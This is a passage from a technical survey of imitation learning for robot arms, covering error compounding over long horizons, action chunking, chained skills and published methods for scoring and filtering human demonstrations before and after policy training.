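The proof uses whole rollouts instead of single steps. If the policy and the demonstrator begin from the same start, their rollouts are identical until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree doesn't depend on which of them is in control. The loss is at most that chance multiplied by $R$. Adding up errors step by step can greatly overstate the loss. For example, if the handle faces the wall in one scene in a hundred, and the policy gets every step wrong in those scenes, its error rate per step is 1%. Over 600 steps, that averages six errors per rollout, even though 99 rollouts in 100 contain no error.

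The result holds only if the model can represent the demonstrator's policy, which it cannot do if the operator relies on memory or on something outside the camera's view. The model must also use the same network at every step. If it learns a separate rule for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $H$ and the old dependence on $H$ returns. The formula from Rajaraman and colleagues describes that case. Finally, the total reward must not grow with the length of the task. The mug task meets this condition because its total reward is at most 3, however long it takes.

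If the demonstrator is random, as any mixture of operators is, the guarantee weakens from $1/T$ to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving the loss can take four times the data. The faster rate above still holds on average over all the datasets the operators might have produced, but the loss from a single dataset can be higher than that average.

The table shows what the number of demonstrations must be multiplied by to keep the loss the same when the horizon doubles, according to Foster and colleagues' bounds.

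| Policy and demonstrator | Total reward fixed | Up to 1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rule for each step, deterministic demonstrator | 2 | 4 |
| One shared network, deterministic demonstrator | 1 | 2 |
| One shared network, random demonstrator | 1 | 4 |

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) argue in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that this bound doesn't work for robots. A policy can copy a chess move exactly, but it can't copy a joint speed to the last decimal place. If the demonstrator is deterministic and actions are continuous, the policy's action will differ slightly from the demonstrator's at the first step, so the chance of a disagreement is 1 and the bound is useless. The loss then depends on whether small deviations grow.

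They prove that deviations can grow exponentially even in a system that looks easy. Their demonstrator is smooth and deterministic, and disturbances to the system die out on their own. Nevertheless, for any learning method that outputs a smooth, single-step policy with at most a fixed amount of noise, there is a case where the loss is at least proportional to

$$\min\{1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon_T,\;c\},$$

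where $\varepsilon_T$ is the error achievable on the demonstrator's own states and $c$ is a ceiling. A deviation growing at 5% a step doubles every 14 steps. At ten commands a second, a tenth of a millimetre becomes more than a centimetre in ten seconds. If the system itself can be unstable, the factor is $2^H$ and no method that learns only from the demonstrations avoids it, whatever kind of policy it produces.

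The reason is that good demonstrations contain too little information about how to correct a deviation. In a simplified version, a deviation $x$ evolves as

$$x_{t+1}=\xi\rho\,x_t+u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the correction, $\rho$ is slightly above 1, and $\xi$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. The demonstrator never deviates, so the recordings don't reveal which sign is right. If the policy corrects in proportion to the deviation, $u_t=kx_t$, the deviation is multiplied at each step by $k+\rho$ in one case and $k-\rho$ in the other. Whatever $k$ is, at least one of these has size $\rho$ or more, so in that case the deviation grows.

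These are worst cases, and a given robot may not be one of them. Foster and colleagues tested their prediction on a simulated walking robot, which has continuous actions, and on an Atari game. In both, the loss did not grow with the horizon when they scaled rewards to a fixed total. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth if the demonstrator reliably recovers from disturbances and the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path.

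In experiments on the constructed system, the validation loss fell during training while the rollouts got worse. Random actions eventually beat every learned policy because the system damped them. Among the learned policies, diffusion did better than squared-error regression, and executing actions in chunks helped further.

### Why executing chunks helps

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain the benefit through stability. A system is stable in their sense if two runs with slightly different actions, $u$ and $u'$, drift back together. For runs from the same starting state,

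$$\|x_t-x'_t\|\le C\sum_{j=1}^{t-1}\rho^{\,t-1-j}\,\|u_j-u'_j\|,\qquad 0<\rho<1 .$$

If no action is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the right-hand side never exceeds $C\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$, however long the task. But a policy that reacts at every step can respond to its own deviations with bad corrections, so the action errors themselves grow. A robot can't react while it executes a chunk, which gives the system time to damp the error. Under further conditions on the policy's smoothness and stability, fairly short chunks provably keep the error over the whole run within a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrator's states.

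This guarantee requires the robot to execute several actions from each chunk before replanning, so predicting a long chunk but executing only its first action isn't enough. The physical system must also be stable without feedback from the policy, which for an arm usually means commanding positions and leaving a fast low-level controller to track them. For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the commands the robot executes in some of the demonstrations, while recording the actions the demonstrator intended. The recordings then show how the demonstrator recovers from the resulting errors.

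*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tests whether errors shrink over time. In twelve simulated manipulation tasks, Goyal changed one action by about the policy's typical error, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and tracked the deviation. Over 24 steps, the deviation clearly shrank in at most 5.5% of states in any task and clearly grew in 3% to 31%, depending on the task. The other states showed no clear change. Over 8 steps, the deviation grew in 40% to 85% of states, because most of the growth came early and then leveled off. Replanning at every step often stopped the growth but rarely made the deviation shrink.

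This differs from both the steady damping that the guarantee for chunks assumes and unbounded exponential growth. However, each test involved only one error, while a real policy keeps making new ones.

A popular explanation for chunks is that they cut the number of decisions. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested this with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. A delayed policy makes just as many decisions as an ordinary one. Success rates for diffusion policies were:

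| Benchmark | Single step | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Libero-10 (long tasks) | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

On the two Libero sets, a fixed delay did about as well as chunks or better, so having fewer decisions can't be the main reason chunks help there. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that an older observation helps because the robot had drifted less when it was taken. It also lets the policy reproduce a pause of fixed length, which a single-step policy can't do. In Tool Hang, a precise task, a fixed delay recovered only half of the benefit of chunks, while varying the delay at random recovered nearly all of it. The researchers think chunks act like an ensemble, because the robot draws on predictions made from observations of many ages.

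Their theory gives the same worst-case bound for chunks and delays. With smooth, deterministic dynamics, a chunk or delay of $k$ steps lowers the bound for an $H$-step task from order $2^H$ to order $(k+1)^{H/k}$. For $H=40$ and $k=10$, that is a drop from about a trillion to about 15,000. For an arm that moves almost exactly to each commanded position, the bound grows only quadratically with $H$, and chunks or delays divide it by $k$.

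On Libero, success with single-step execution falls from 69% on the general set to 20% on the long tasks, while success with chunks barely changes. The two sets differ in more than length, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests trying several executed chunk lengths before collecting more demonstrations.

### Chained skills and hand-offs

When a task consists of separate skills, errors also multiply from one skill to the next. Take five stages in a row, each as hard as the mug grasp. A policy fitted to the mixture of both operators succeeds at each stage 62% of the time, and one that matches operator A succeeds 90% of the time:

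$$0.62^5\approx 0.09,\qquad 0.90^5\approx 0.59 .$$

A 28-point difference in success rate per stage becomes a sixfold difference over the whole task. To finish all five stages 90% of the time, a robot needs to succeed at each one about 98% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the stages are independent, so that each skill succeeds as often after the earlier ones as it does alone. The exact formula uses conditional probabilities:

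$$P(\text{all succeed})=\prod_{i=1}^{5}P(\text{stage } i \text{ succeeds}\mid \text{stages }1,\dots,i-1\text{ succeeded}).$$

Assuming that stages succeed or fail independently can underestimate the success rate over a long task. If the policy has memorised its demonstrations, it may succeed at every stage in 62% of kitchens and fail at every stage in the others. Its success rate over five stages is then 62%, rather than the 9% calculated by assuming independence.

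It is too optimistic when skills don't fit together. Wan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *LodeStar*, give each subtask a set of valid starting states and a set of valid end states. A hand-off failure happens when one skill ends in a state from which the next can't work. For example, the robot may pick up the mug by the rim, which counts as a successful grasp, but every recording of the placing skill may begin with the mug held by the handle. A harmless habit in one skill has then caused a failure in the next. If each of the four hand-offs works 90% of the time, the 59% above drops to

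$$0.90^5\times0.90^4\approx 0.39 .$$

Mishra, Xue and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generative Skill Chaining* that choosing skills one at a time is short-sighted, because how a robot grasps a tool may decide whether it can use the tool later. For each skill, they train a diffusion model that covers the starting state, settings and end state together. At run time they sample the whole chain jointly, so that each end state suits the next skill.

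Wan and colleagues widen the range of states that each skill can handle. They split a few human demonstrations into skills, vary the start and end states in simulation, and generate movements to connect one skill to the next. On three real tasks (watering a plant, assembling a light bulb and handling liquid), their system's success rate beat that of earlier methods by an average of 25%. Another remedy is reinforcement learning on the whole task. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied it in *REFINE-DP* to a humanoid whose motion planner, learned from demonstrations, had drifted over long tasks, and they report over 90% success in simulation.

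Evaluators can separate weak skills from bad hand-offs by testing each skill twice, once from the starting states in its own demonstrations and once from wherever the previous skill actually stops. A success rate for the whole task combines both kinds of failure. If placing the mug works 90% of the time from recorded starts but only 70% after the robot's own grasps, the 20-point drop comes from the hand-off, and more demonstrations from the same recorded starts are unlikely to fix it.

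## Scoring demonstrations before any policy is trained

Testing a policy requires a trained model and many hours of rollouts. Before training, an engineer can look for faults in the demonstrations using only the logged positions, commands and images. The engineer can also rank the demonstrations with one of several published scores, which take from ten seconds to about five hours to compute for a set of 300.

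### What to look for in the recordings

*An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) describes jerky or oscillating motion, long pauses, and repeated trial and error as typical of novices' demonstrations. An inspection should also cover outright failures and two problems that can be seen only by comparing many recordings. Most of these signs can also have harmless causes.

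| Fault | Sign in the recordings | Harmless cause of the same sign |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempt | Object not at its goal in the last frames | Recording stopped a moment early |
| Correction | Extra gripper closings, reversals of direction | A useful recovery from a slip |
| Pause | Many steps with almost no movement | Waiting for the door to stop swinging |
| Jerky motion | Sudden changes in acceleration | Contact with an object, or dropped frames |
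| Inconsistent strategies | Different actions from nearly the same state | Two equally good routes |
| Narrow starting positions | First frames nearly identical across the set | A robot that will always start there |

A short script can count most of these faults. To put the mug away, the robot has to close its gripper twice, once on the cupboard handle and once on the mug, so a recording in which the gripper closes four times probably contains two missed grasps. A narrow range of starting positions is a fault of the whole dataset, so deleting demonstrations can't fix it and may narrow the range further.

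### Operator skill in robomimic

The best-known experiment on operator skill comes from *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which released its data as the robomimic benchmark. Six people steered simulated robot arms with their smartphones while watching a video stream. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and the researchers labelled their recordings "better", "okay" and "worse". For most tasks, each person recorded 50 successful demonstrations. One experienced operator recorded a separate set of 200.

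The table gives results for Square, a task where the arm picks up a square nut and fits it over a rod. Plain cloning chooses each action from only the current observation, while the recurrent policy also uses recent history.

| Demonstrations | Average length | Plain cloning | Recurrent policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 from one expert | 151 steps | 79% | 84% |
| 300 from all six operators | 269 steps | 53% | 78% |
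| 100 "better" | 185 steps | 59% | 66% |
| 100 "okay" | 265 steps | 27% | 45% |
| 100 "worse" | 357 steps | 22% | 39% |
| 100 "better" and 100 "worse" | 271 steps | 47% | 73% |

The expert's 200 demonstrations beat the mixed 300 with both policies. But adding the "worse" recordings to the "better" ones cost plain cloning 12 points and gained the recurrent policy 7, so whether a poor demonstration does harm depends partly on the model that will learn from it. (All these figures come from the best checkpoint of each training run, which flatters them.)

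Skill and speed are hard to separate in this data. The "worse" operators took nearly twice as many steps as the "better" ones, so any score that rises with demonstration length will appear to detect skill.

Policies have since caught up on the easier tasks. Sojib and colleagues trained diffusion policies on the full six-operator sets and reached 91% to 97% on Can, where the robot moves a drink can between bins, and 87% on Square. *Learning from the Best* (Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui, 2026) reports 76% on Square and only 39% on Transport, a long task in which two arms hand over a hammer. The recurrent policy had already reached 77% and 42% on those two tasks in 2021, working from camera images. A curation method therefore has much more room to show an improvement on Transport than on Can.

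### Action consistency and state diversity

Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, proposed two measures that compare each recorded state with its neighbours. Let $D$ be the set of recorded state-action pairs and $C(s)$ the group of pairs whose states lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of $s$. Let $\bar a(s)$ be the average action in that group. Then

$$\text{ActionVariance}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\|a-\bar a(s)\|^2,\qquad \text{StateSimilarity}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\frac{|C(s)|}{|D|}.$$

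Action variance is high when people act differently in nearly the same situation, for example when half reach left around the kettle and half reach right. State similarity is the average share of the dataset that lies close to a given state, so a low value means the states are diverse.

Neither measure requires training a policy. The six-operator Can set has about 63,000 pairs, so there are roughly two billion distances to compute, which one computer can do easily. Camera images need an encoder first, because distances between raw pixels mean little. The user also has to choose $\epsilon$. A value that is too small leaves every state alone in its group, with zero variance, and one that is too large groups together different stages of the task.

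On robomimic's Square data, the action variance was 0.062 for the "better" operators, 0.099 for "okay" and 0.061 for "worse". The "worse" data therefore looked the most consistent, although policies trained on it succeeded only 2% of the time in Belkhale and colleagues' own runs. The team had noticed the "worse" operators grasping different parts of the nut, and they suspect that a measure of single steps misses such differences. Sparse data may also have lowered the variance, since the "worse" states had fewer close neighbours whose actions could be compared.

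State diversity has a different weakness as a score, because a count of nearby states doesn't measure whether the recorded actions show how to respond to a disturbance. Belkhale and colleagues demonstrated this by steering a simulated point around an obstacle. They built two kinds of dataset with equally spread-out states. In one, random disturbances pushed the point around while the demonstrator acted correctly. In the other, the demonstrator's own actions were noisy. With ten demonstrations and medium noise, policies trained on the first kind succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 79% for the second. Diversity helped when the demonstrations included correct responses to disturbances.

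### Mutual information between states and actions

DemInf, the method of Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, combines consistency and variety in one number. Mutual information measures how much knowing the state $S$ reduces uncertainty about the action $A$:

$$I(S;A)=H(A)-H(A\mid S).$$

The first term is large when the dataset as a whole contains many different actions. The second is small when the state nearly determines the action. Without the first term, a robot that did the same thing in every state would get a perfect score for consistency.

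Estimating these entropies directly from a few hundred demonstrations is impractical, so DemInf counts neighbours:

1. Train one variational autoencoder on the observations and another on the action chunks, and replace each with its short code.
2. For each state-chunk pair, find the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, where two pairs count as close only if both their states and their actions are close.
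3. Count how many states, $n_s$, and how many action chunks, $n_a$, lie within that distance when considered separately.
4. Score the pair as $-\psi(n_s+1)-\psi(n_a+1)$, leaving out constants, where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm.
5. Clip extreme values and average over the demonstration.

Suppose $k$ is 5. If everyone moves the gripper down near the mug's handle, the five nearest pairs are very close and $n_s$ is about 5. If people's actions there vary widely, the search has to go much further to find five matching pairs and may pass 50 states, which lowers the pair's score by about 2.2.

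The averaging in the last step is essential. Hejna and colleagues found that even good demonstrations score lowest around the grasp, because the exact moment when a person closes the gripper is hard to predict. Deleting low-scoring timesteps would therefore remove the grasps and keep the easy movement toward the object.

Filtering with DemInf raised success on the image version of Can by more than 10% over training on everything. In Square, it was the only method tested that improved on the full dataset. Tests on a real arm covered two tasks, with half the demonstrations deliberately poor. In one, putting a pen in a cup, training on the filtered half worked far better than training on a random half, but training on all the data worked slightly better still. The paper suggests that this harder task needed the extra images even though the actions recorded with them were bad.

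Sojib and colleagues timed DemInf at 300 minutes per robomimic task, including encoder training. Its main weakness is that it measures agreement, so it gives high scores to a mistake that everyone makes in the same way and low scores to one person's better method. It also assumes that every demonstration succeeded, and it doesn't reward varied starting positions.

### Smoothness and path geometry

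RINSE, a method from Kulkarni and colleagues, relies on a finding from the study of human movement that skilled people move smoothly. It scores demonstrations in two ways, neither of which requires training a model.

Spectral arc length (SAL), which clinicians use to grade patients' reaching movements, takes the speed of the robot's hand over time and breaks it into frequencies with a Fourier transform. Let $\Delta f$ be the fixed spacing between neighbouring frequencies, and $\Delta L_k$ the change in the logarithm of the signal's strength on moving up to the $k$-th frequency from the one below. For a recording of $T$ steps,

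$$\text{SAL}=-\sum_{k=1}^{T/2}\sqrt{(\Delta f)^2+(\Delta L_k)^2}.$$

Spectral arc length is the length of the curve formed by a motion's frequency spectrum, with a minus sign, so values closer to zero mean smoother motion. Many small adjustments make the curve longer and more jagged than a single deliberate reach does.

Trajectory-envelope distance (TED) measures how far the hand strays from a smoothed copy of its own path. RINSE cuts the recording wherever the gripper opens or closes, so that the abrupt change at a grasp doesn't count against the operator. It fits a smooth curve to each piece, aligns the curve with the recording in time, and averages the remaining distance in position and orientation. Lower scores are better. Both scores take less than a second per demonstration to compute.

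The most striking result was on Transport, where a diffusion policy trained on the 50 demonstrations with the best SAL succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 39% for one trained on all 300. Choosing 50 by TED gave 46%. Using the 50 recordings in which two "better" operators worked together gave 42%, so SAL also beat selection by operator label. The gains were less consistent on other tasks. On Square, 50 of 300 demonstrations gave 72% with SAL and 75% with TED, compared with 76% for the full set, though the TED subset needed only about a tenth of the training steps. On Tool Hang, half the demonstrations gave 71% with SAL and 58% with TED, compared with 63% for the full set.

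On a real robot pushing a block, a policy trained on the 100 smoothest of 200 demonstrations, as ranked by TED, succeeded in 88% of trials. Training on all 200 gave 68%, and training on random sets of 100 gave an average of 59%. Each policy had only 25 trials, so any one of these rates could easily be off by several points, but errors of that size can't explain the gap between TED and the random sets.

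SAL gives a slower recording of the same motion a worse score, because its sum has $T/2$ terms and each picks up some noise. *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (Bassi, 2026) found a correlation of 0.97 between recording length and SAL roughness in the Can data. Once recordings were similar in length, SAL was little better than chance at separating "better" from "worse" operators. The Transport experiment therefore can't show how much of the gain came from smoothness and how much from speed.

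TED doesn't grow with duration in this way, but it penalises large, purposeful movements that a simple curve can't follow. In one failed run that Bassi describes, the gripper hovered over the can, opening and closing without ever placing it. That run scored 0.042, which is better than the 0.144 scored by a successful run.

### Spectral power, worked by hand

Sojib and colleagues use an even simpler score. They take the position of the robot's hand along each of three axes, compute its Fourier transform $X(k)$, and add up the squared magnitudes:

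$$W=\sum_{\text{axes}}\;\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}|X(k)|^2,\qquad X(k)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}x(t)\,e^{-2\pi i kt/T}.$$

Lower $W$ is supposed to mean a better demonstration, because corrections and oscillations add power at high frequencies. Ranking the demonstrations for a robomimic task took ten seconds.

In an invented example, two operators each make a reach along one axis, recorded as four positions in centimetres. The steady operator moves through 0, 1, 2, 3. The other lunges, backs off and returns, moving through 0, 3, 1, 3. With four samples, the multipliers for $k=1$ are $1, -i, -1, i$, so the steady reach gives $-i-2+3i=-2+2i$, whose squared magnitude is 8. The other entries follow in the same way.

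| Reach | $k=0$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady (0, 1, 2, 3) | 36 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 56 |
| Corrected (0, 3, 1, 3) | 49 | 1 | 25 | 1 | 76 |

The $k=2$ column holds the fastest oscillation these samples can represent. Its value is 25 for the reach with the correction and 4 for the steady reach. The steady reach also gets the lower total, as it should.

Now suppose the steady operator makes the same reach at half speed: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3. This is just as smooth, but $W$ rises to about 159, more than twice the score of the fumbled reach. The reason is a standard identity, Parseval's theorem:

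$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}|X(k)|^2=T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}x(t)^2 .$$

The power summed over all frequencies depends on the recording's length and the hand's distance from the origin, but not on the order of the positions. Subtracting the average position first removes the dependence on the origin, but the slow reach still ranks last, with 49 against 20 and 27. Also dividing by $T^2$ puts it first. Sojib and colleagues define the power only up to a constant factor, so anyone using the score needs to check how their software scales it. Summing the power at only the high frequencies would measure the jitter more directly.

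The score has nevertheless worked well on very untidy data. Sojib and colleagues tested it on Layman2, which contains demonstrations of Can and Square by 15 non-experts. Keeping the best-scoring half raised a diffusion policy's success on Can from 31% to 86% with object positions as input, and from 5% to 21% with images. On robomimic's cleaner Square data, success rose by a few points with object positions and fell by a few points with images.

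They also asked five older adults, most of them around 80, to teach a robot to open a microwave. Fine-tuning the VLA π0.5 on each person's demonstrations gave an average success rate of 15%. Keeping only the best 60% of demonstrations raised it to 38% when they were ranked by $W$ and to 27% when they were ranked by DemInf. The comparisons included path length and jerk but not duration, so filtering by duration alone might have achieved some of the same improvement.

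### Smooth, predictable and still wrong

These scores measure how someone moved or how closely people agreed, and neither is the same as doing the task well. An operator who smoothly grasps every mug by the rim scores well on all of them, even if the placing skill needs the mug to be held by the handle. Likewise, if most operators open the cupboard first, DemInf will rate that habit as highly predictable and give a lower score to the rare recording that starts with the mug.

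Robomimic includes a test of this problem. An experienced operator recorded 100 pairs of demonstrations of the Can task, with both demonstrations in a pair beginning from the same start. In one, the operator puts the can in the bin, and in the other, deliberately tosses it out of reach. All four motion measures that Bassi tried tended to rank the toss higher, partly because it was shorter. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) found that scores computed from actions alone missed structural errors, and it recommends measures that also track the states.

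A filter can also reject good demonstrations because the situation was difficult. When a mug is at the back of the counter, behind the kettle, even a good operator has to slow down and adjust. Those recordings will look rough next to ones with the mug in the open, so a filter may remove most of the robot's data for that position. It may remove recoveries for the same reason, although they contain the corrections a policy needs when it drifts.

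### Before deleting anything

1. **Settle which demonstrations succeeded.** RINSE and DemInf both assume that someone has already removed the failures. A person or a sensor at the goal should decide this, since a smoothness score can't.
2. **Compare the score with duration.** If the two rankings nearly match, the score adds little to a stopwatch. Ranking again among recordings of similar length shows whether anything else remains. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) suggests cutting every recording to the length of the shortest successful one. That removes the effect of length, but in slow recordings it also removes the final placement from the scoring.
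3. **Watch the extremes.** Ten recordings from each end of the ranking are usually enough to reveal whether low scores go to poor operators, awkward starting positions or a faulty sensor.
4. **Plot what would remain.** Starting positions, grasp types, the order of subtasks and recoveries should all still be there. If one of them has nearly vanished, rank within each group and remove a few from each.
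5. **Consider the size of the dataset.** Deleting half of 80 demonstrations is riskier than deleting half of 3,000, and the pen-in-cup result shows that even poor recordings can help a policy learn from images.

Setting rejected recordings aside is safer than erasing them. *TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that offline quality scores have no direct link to how a policy performs when it runs, so a ranking may turn out to be wrong once someone uses it to train a policy.

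## Choosing demonstrations by their effect on the trained policy

The surest way to learn whether a demonstration helps is to train one policy with it and another without it, then compare their success rates. Doing this for 300 demonstrations would take 300 extra training runs and tens of thousands of rollouts. Several recent methods instead estimate this effect from a single training run, usually with a few dozen rollouts.

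### Why finding faults isn't enough

A score that detects faulty demonstrations accurately can still be a poor way to choose training data. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* reports a test with a simulated arm that carries a bowl to a plate. In 64 of the 80 demonstrations, the gripper opened partway through the lift and dropped the bowl. A policy trained on all 80 succeeded 3.3% of the time, and a policy trained on only the 16 clean ones succeeded 93.3% of the time.

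The experiment then used each of seven scores to select 60 demonstrations to keep. The score based on when the gripper opened was the best at detecting faults. Given one clean and one faulty demonstration, it ranked the clean one higher about 80% of the time, but the policy trained on its selection succeeded in only 13.3% of rollouts. A score based on similarity to the average clean path ranked the clean one higher only about 64% of the time, but its policy succeeded in 90% of rollouts. Across all seven scores, detection accuracy and policy success had a rank correlation of −0.14, which is indistinguishable from zero.

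Selecting by gripper score had kept faulty recordings in which the gripper opened late and thrown out some clean ones. But with only 16 clean demonstrations available, any set of 60 contains at least 44 faulty ones. The good and bad policies therefore trained on fairly similar mixtures, and a few recordings probably determined whether the policy's averaged gripper command was open or closed. The exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to other datasets. Bassi reached a similar conclusion about motion scores on machine-generated data for the Can task, where none of the scores recovered the benefit of keeping only the successful demonstrations.

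### Learning from the robot's own failures

A demonstration can also succeed for the person and still be a bad example for the robot. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, describe people picking up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, a grip that tends to slip when a robot copies it. Their method, Demo-SCORE, uses rollouts to find such strategies:

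1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations, and run rollouts from several checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training).
2. For each checkpoint except the last, train a small classifier to predict from a single state whether the rollout it came from succeeded.
3. Keep the classifier that best predicts the outcomes of the last checkpoint's rollouts.
4. Average its predictions over the states in each demonstration, and drop the demonstrations that score below a threshold.

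Chen and colleagues tested this on Square with six mixtures of human and scripted demonstrations, all of them successful. Average success rose from 79.9% to 94.4%, and still reached 92.0% with fewer than 100 rollouts in total. On four tasks with real robot arms, the average gain was almost 30 points.

Demo-SCORE needs both successful and failed rollouts to train its classifier. The classifier learns only which states tend to occur in failed rollouts, and those states may not reveal which demonstrations caused the failures.

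### Influence functions and CUPID

*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) uses influence functions to trace each rollout's outcome back to the demonstrations. An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more.

Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the average training loss and $\ell(\xi)$ the loss on one demonstration $\xi$. Suppose someone adds a tiny extra weight $\epsilon$ to that demonstration and retrains. At the new minimum the gradient is zero again:

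$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla_\theta\ell(\xi;\theta_\epsilon)=0 .$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon=0$ gives the shift in the parameters without any retraining,

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}=-G^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(\xi),$$

where $G$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $\mathcal{L}$. The performance influence of the demonstration is the resulting change in the policy's expected return $J$:

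$$\Psi(\xi)=\frac{dJ}{d\epsilon}=-\nabla_\theta J^{\top}G^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(\xi).$$

A positive value means that giving the demonstration more weight should make the policy better.

Nobody can compute $\nabla_\theta J$ directly, because it depends on the physics of the robot and its surroundings. Agia and colleagues replace it with a standard identity from reinforcement learning,

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')\Big],$$

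where $\tau$ is a rollout and $R(\tau)$ is $+1$ for a success and $-1$ for a failure. Substituting it gives

$$\Psi(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\Big],$$

$$\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)=-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')^{\top}G^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(s,a),$$

with $H$ the number of steps in the demonstration. The quantity $\Psi_a$ is the action influence. It estimates how much extra weight on one recorded pair $(s,a)$ would raise the log-probability of an action $a'$ that the robot took during the rollout. Demonstrations score well if they made the actions in successful rollouts more likely and the actions in failed rollouts less likely.

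In practice, CUPID replaces the expectation with an average over the robot's actual rollouts. Removing a demonstration $\xi$ from a dataset of $n$ changes the expected return by about $-\Psi(\xi)/n$, and adding a new one changes it by about $+\Psi(\xi)/n$. The engineer can filter an existing dataset by removing the $k$ demonstrations with the lowest scores, or select from a new batch by adding the $k$ with the highest.

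### A ranking of three demonstrations

Suppose the mug dataset has three demonstrations and the trained policy has made two rollouts. In the first, the robot took the mug by the handle and put it away. In the second, it took the mug by the rim and dropped it. The middle columns of the table give invented totals of the action influences for each rollout, already divided by $H$.

| Demonstration | On the success | On the failure | $\Psi$ |
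|---|---|---|---|
| A: takes the handle | +0.6 | −0.2 | $(0.6+0.2)/2=0.40$ |
| B: takes the rim | −0.1 | +0.5 | $(-0.1-0.5)/2=-0.30$ |
| C: long reach, then the handle | +0.4 | +0.3 | $(0.4-0.3)/2=0.05$ |

An engineer who can drop only one demonstration should drop B. This would raise the expected return by an estimated $0.30/3=0.10$, which is 5 percentage points of success because the return runs from $-1$ to $1$.

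With only the failed rollout, the scores would be 0.2 for A, −0.5 for B and −0.3 for C. B still comes last, so CUPID can work without a successful rollout. But C now looks harmful too, because its reaching motion made the failed rollout more likely. When the robot has made both rollouts, C's two influences nearly cancel because the successful rollout contained a similar reach.

### Approximations for diffusion policies

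The formula requires $\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')$, which is hard to compute for a diffusion policy. Agia and colleagues instead used the squared size of the network's predicted noise in both places where a gradient appears. The training loss is the obvious substitute, but they found that it worked poorly and that the training samples it marked as influential rarely resembled the rollout. There is little intuitive reason to use the squared size, but earlier work on image models had found that it predicted the effect of removing training data better than the loss did.

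They also compress each gradient to 4,000 numbers by random projection and approximate the Hessian from the compressed gradients. Even so, calculating the scores takes about as much compute as training the policy.

The theory also assumes that training has reached a proper minimum and that the effects of removing several demonstrations add up. Both assumptions hold only roughly for a neural network, so the ranking of demonstrations is more useful than the predicted increase in return.

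### What happened in the experiments

Agia and colleagues first tested CUPID on robomimic's six-operator data for the Lift, Square and Transport tasks. They scored the data with 100 rollouts, trained diffusion policies on the chosen demonstrations, and measured success over 500 rollouts for each of three random seeds.

DemInf, the mutual-information score, kept the demonstrations with the best operator labels, but policies trained on CUPID's choices matched or beat those trained on DemInf's. The researchers also filtered by the labels themselves, removing the lowest-rated demonstrations first. Average quality rose steadily, but success fell on two of the three tasks. The labels don't measure whether the remaining demonstrations are redundant or cover all the situations the robot will meet.

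The amount of data that could be removed without hurting the policy varied greatly by task. On Lift, the policy trained on all the demonstrations succeeded every time, and about 15% of them were enough to match that result. On Transport, the most demanding task, a version of CUPID that gave half the weight to a quality score beat the original diffusion policy with less than a third of the data. On Square, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

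Three tests on a real arm used 25 rollouts to score the demonstrations and 25 more to evaluate each policy.

In the Figure-8 task, the robot had to tie a rope in a figure-8 pattern. The dataset held 160 demonstrations, split equally among four quality tiers, with retries and uneven progress in the lower tiers. CUPID improved success by 38%, averaged over filtering and selection, and adding the quality score helped further. Judged quality was a good guide to which demonstrations would help the policy, because untidy ones made precise rope handling harder to learn.

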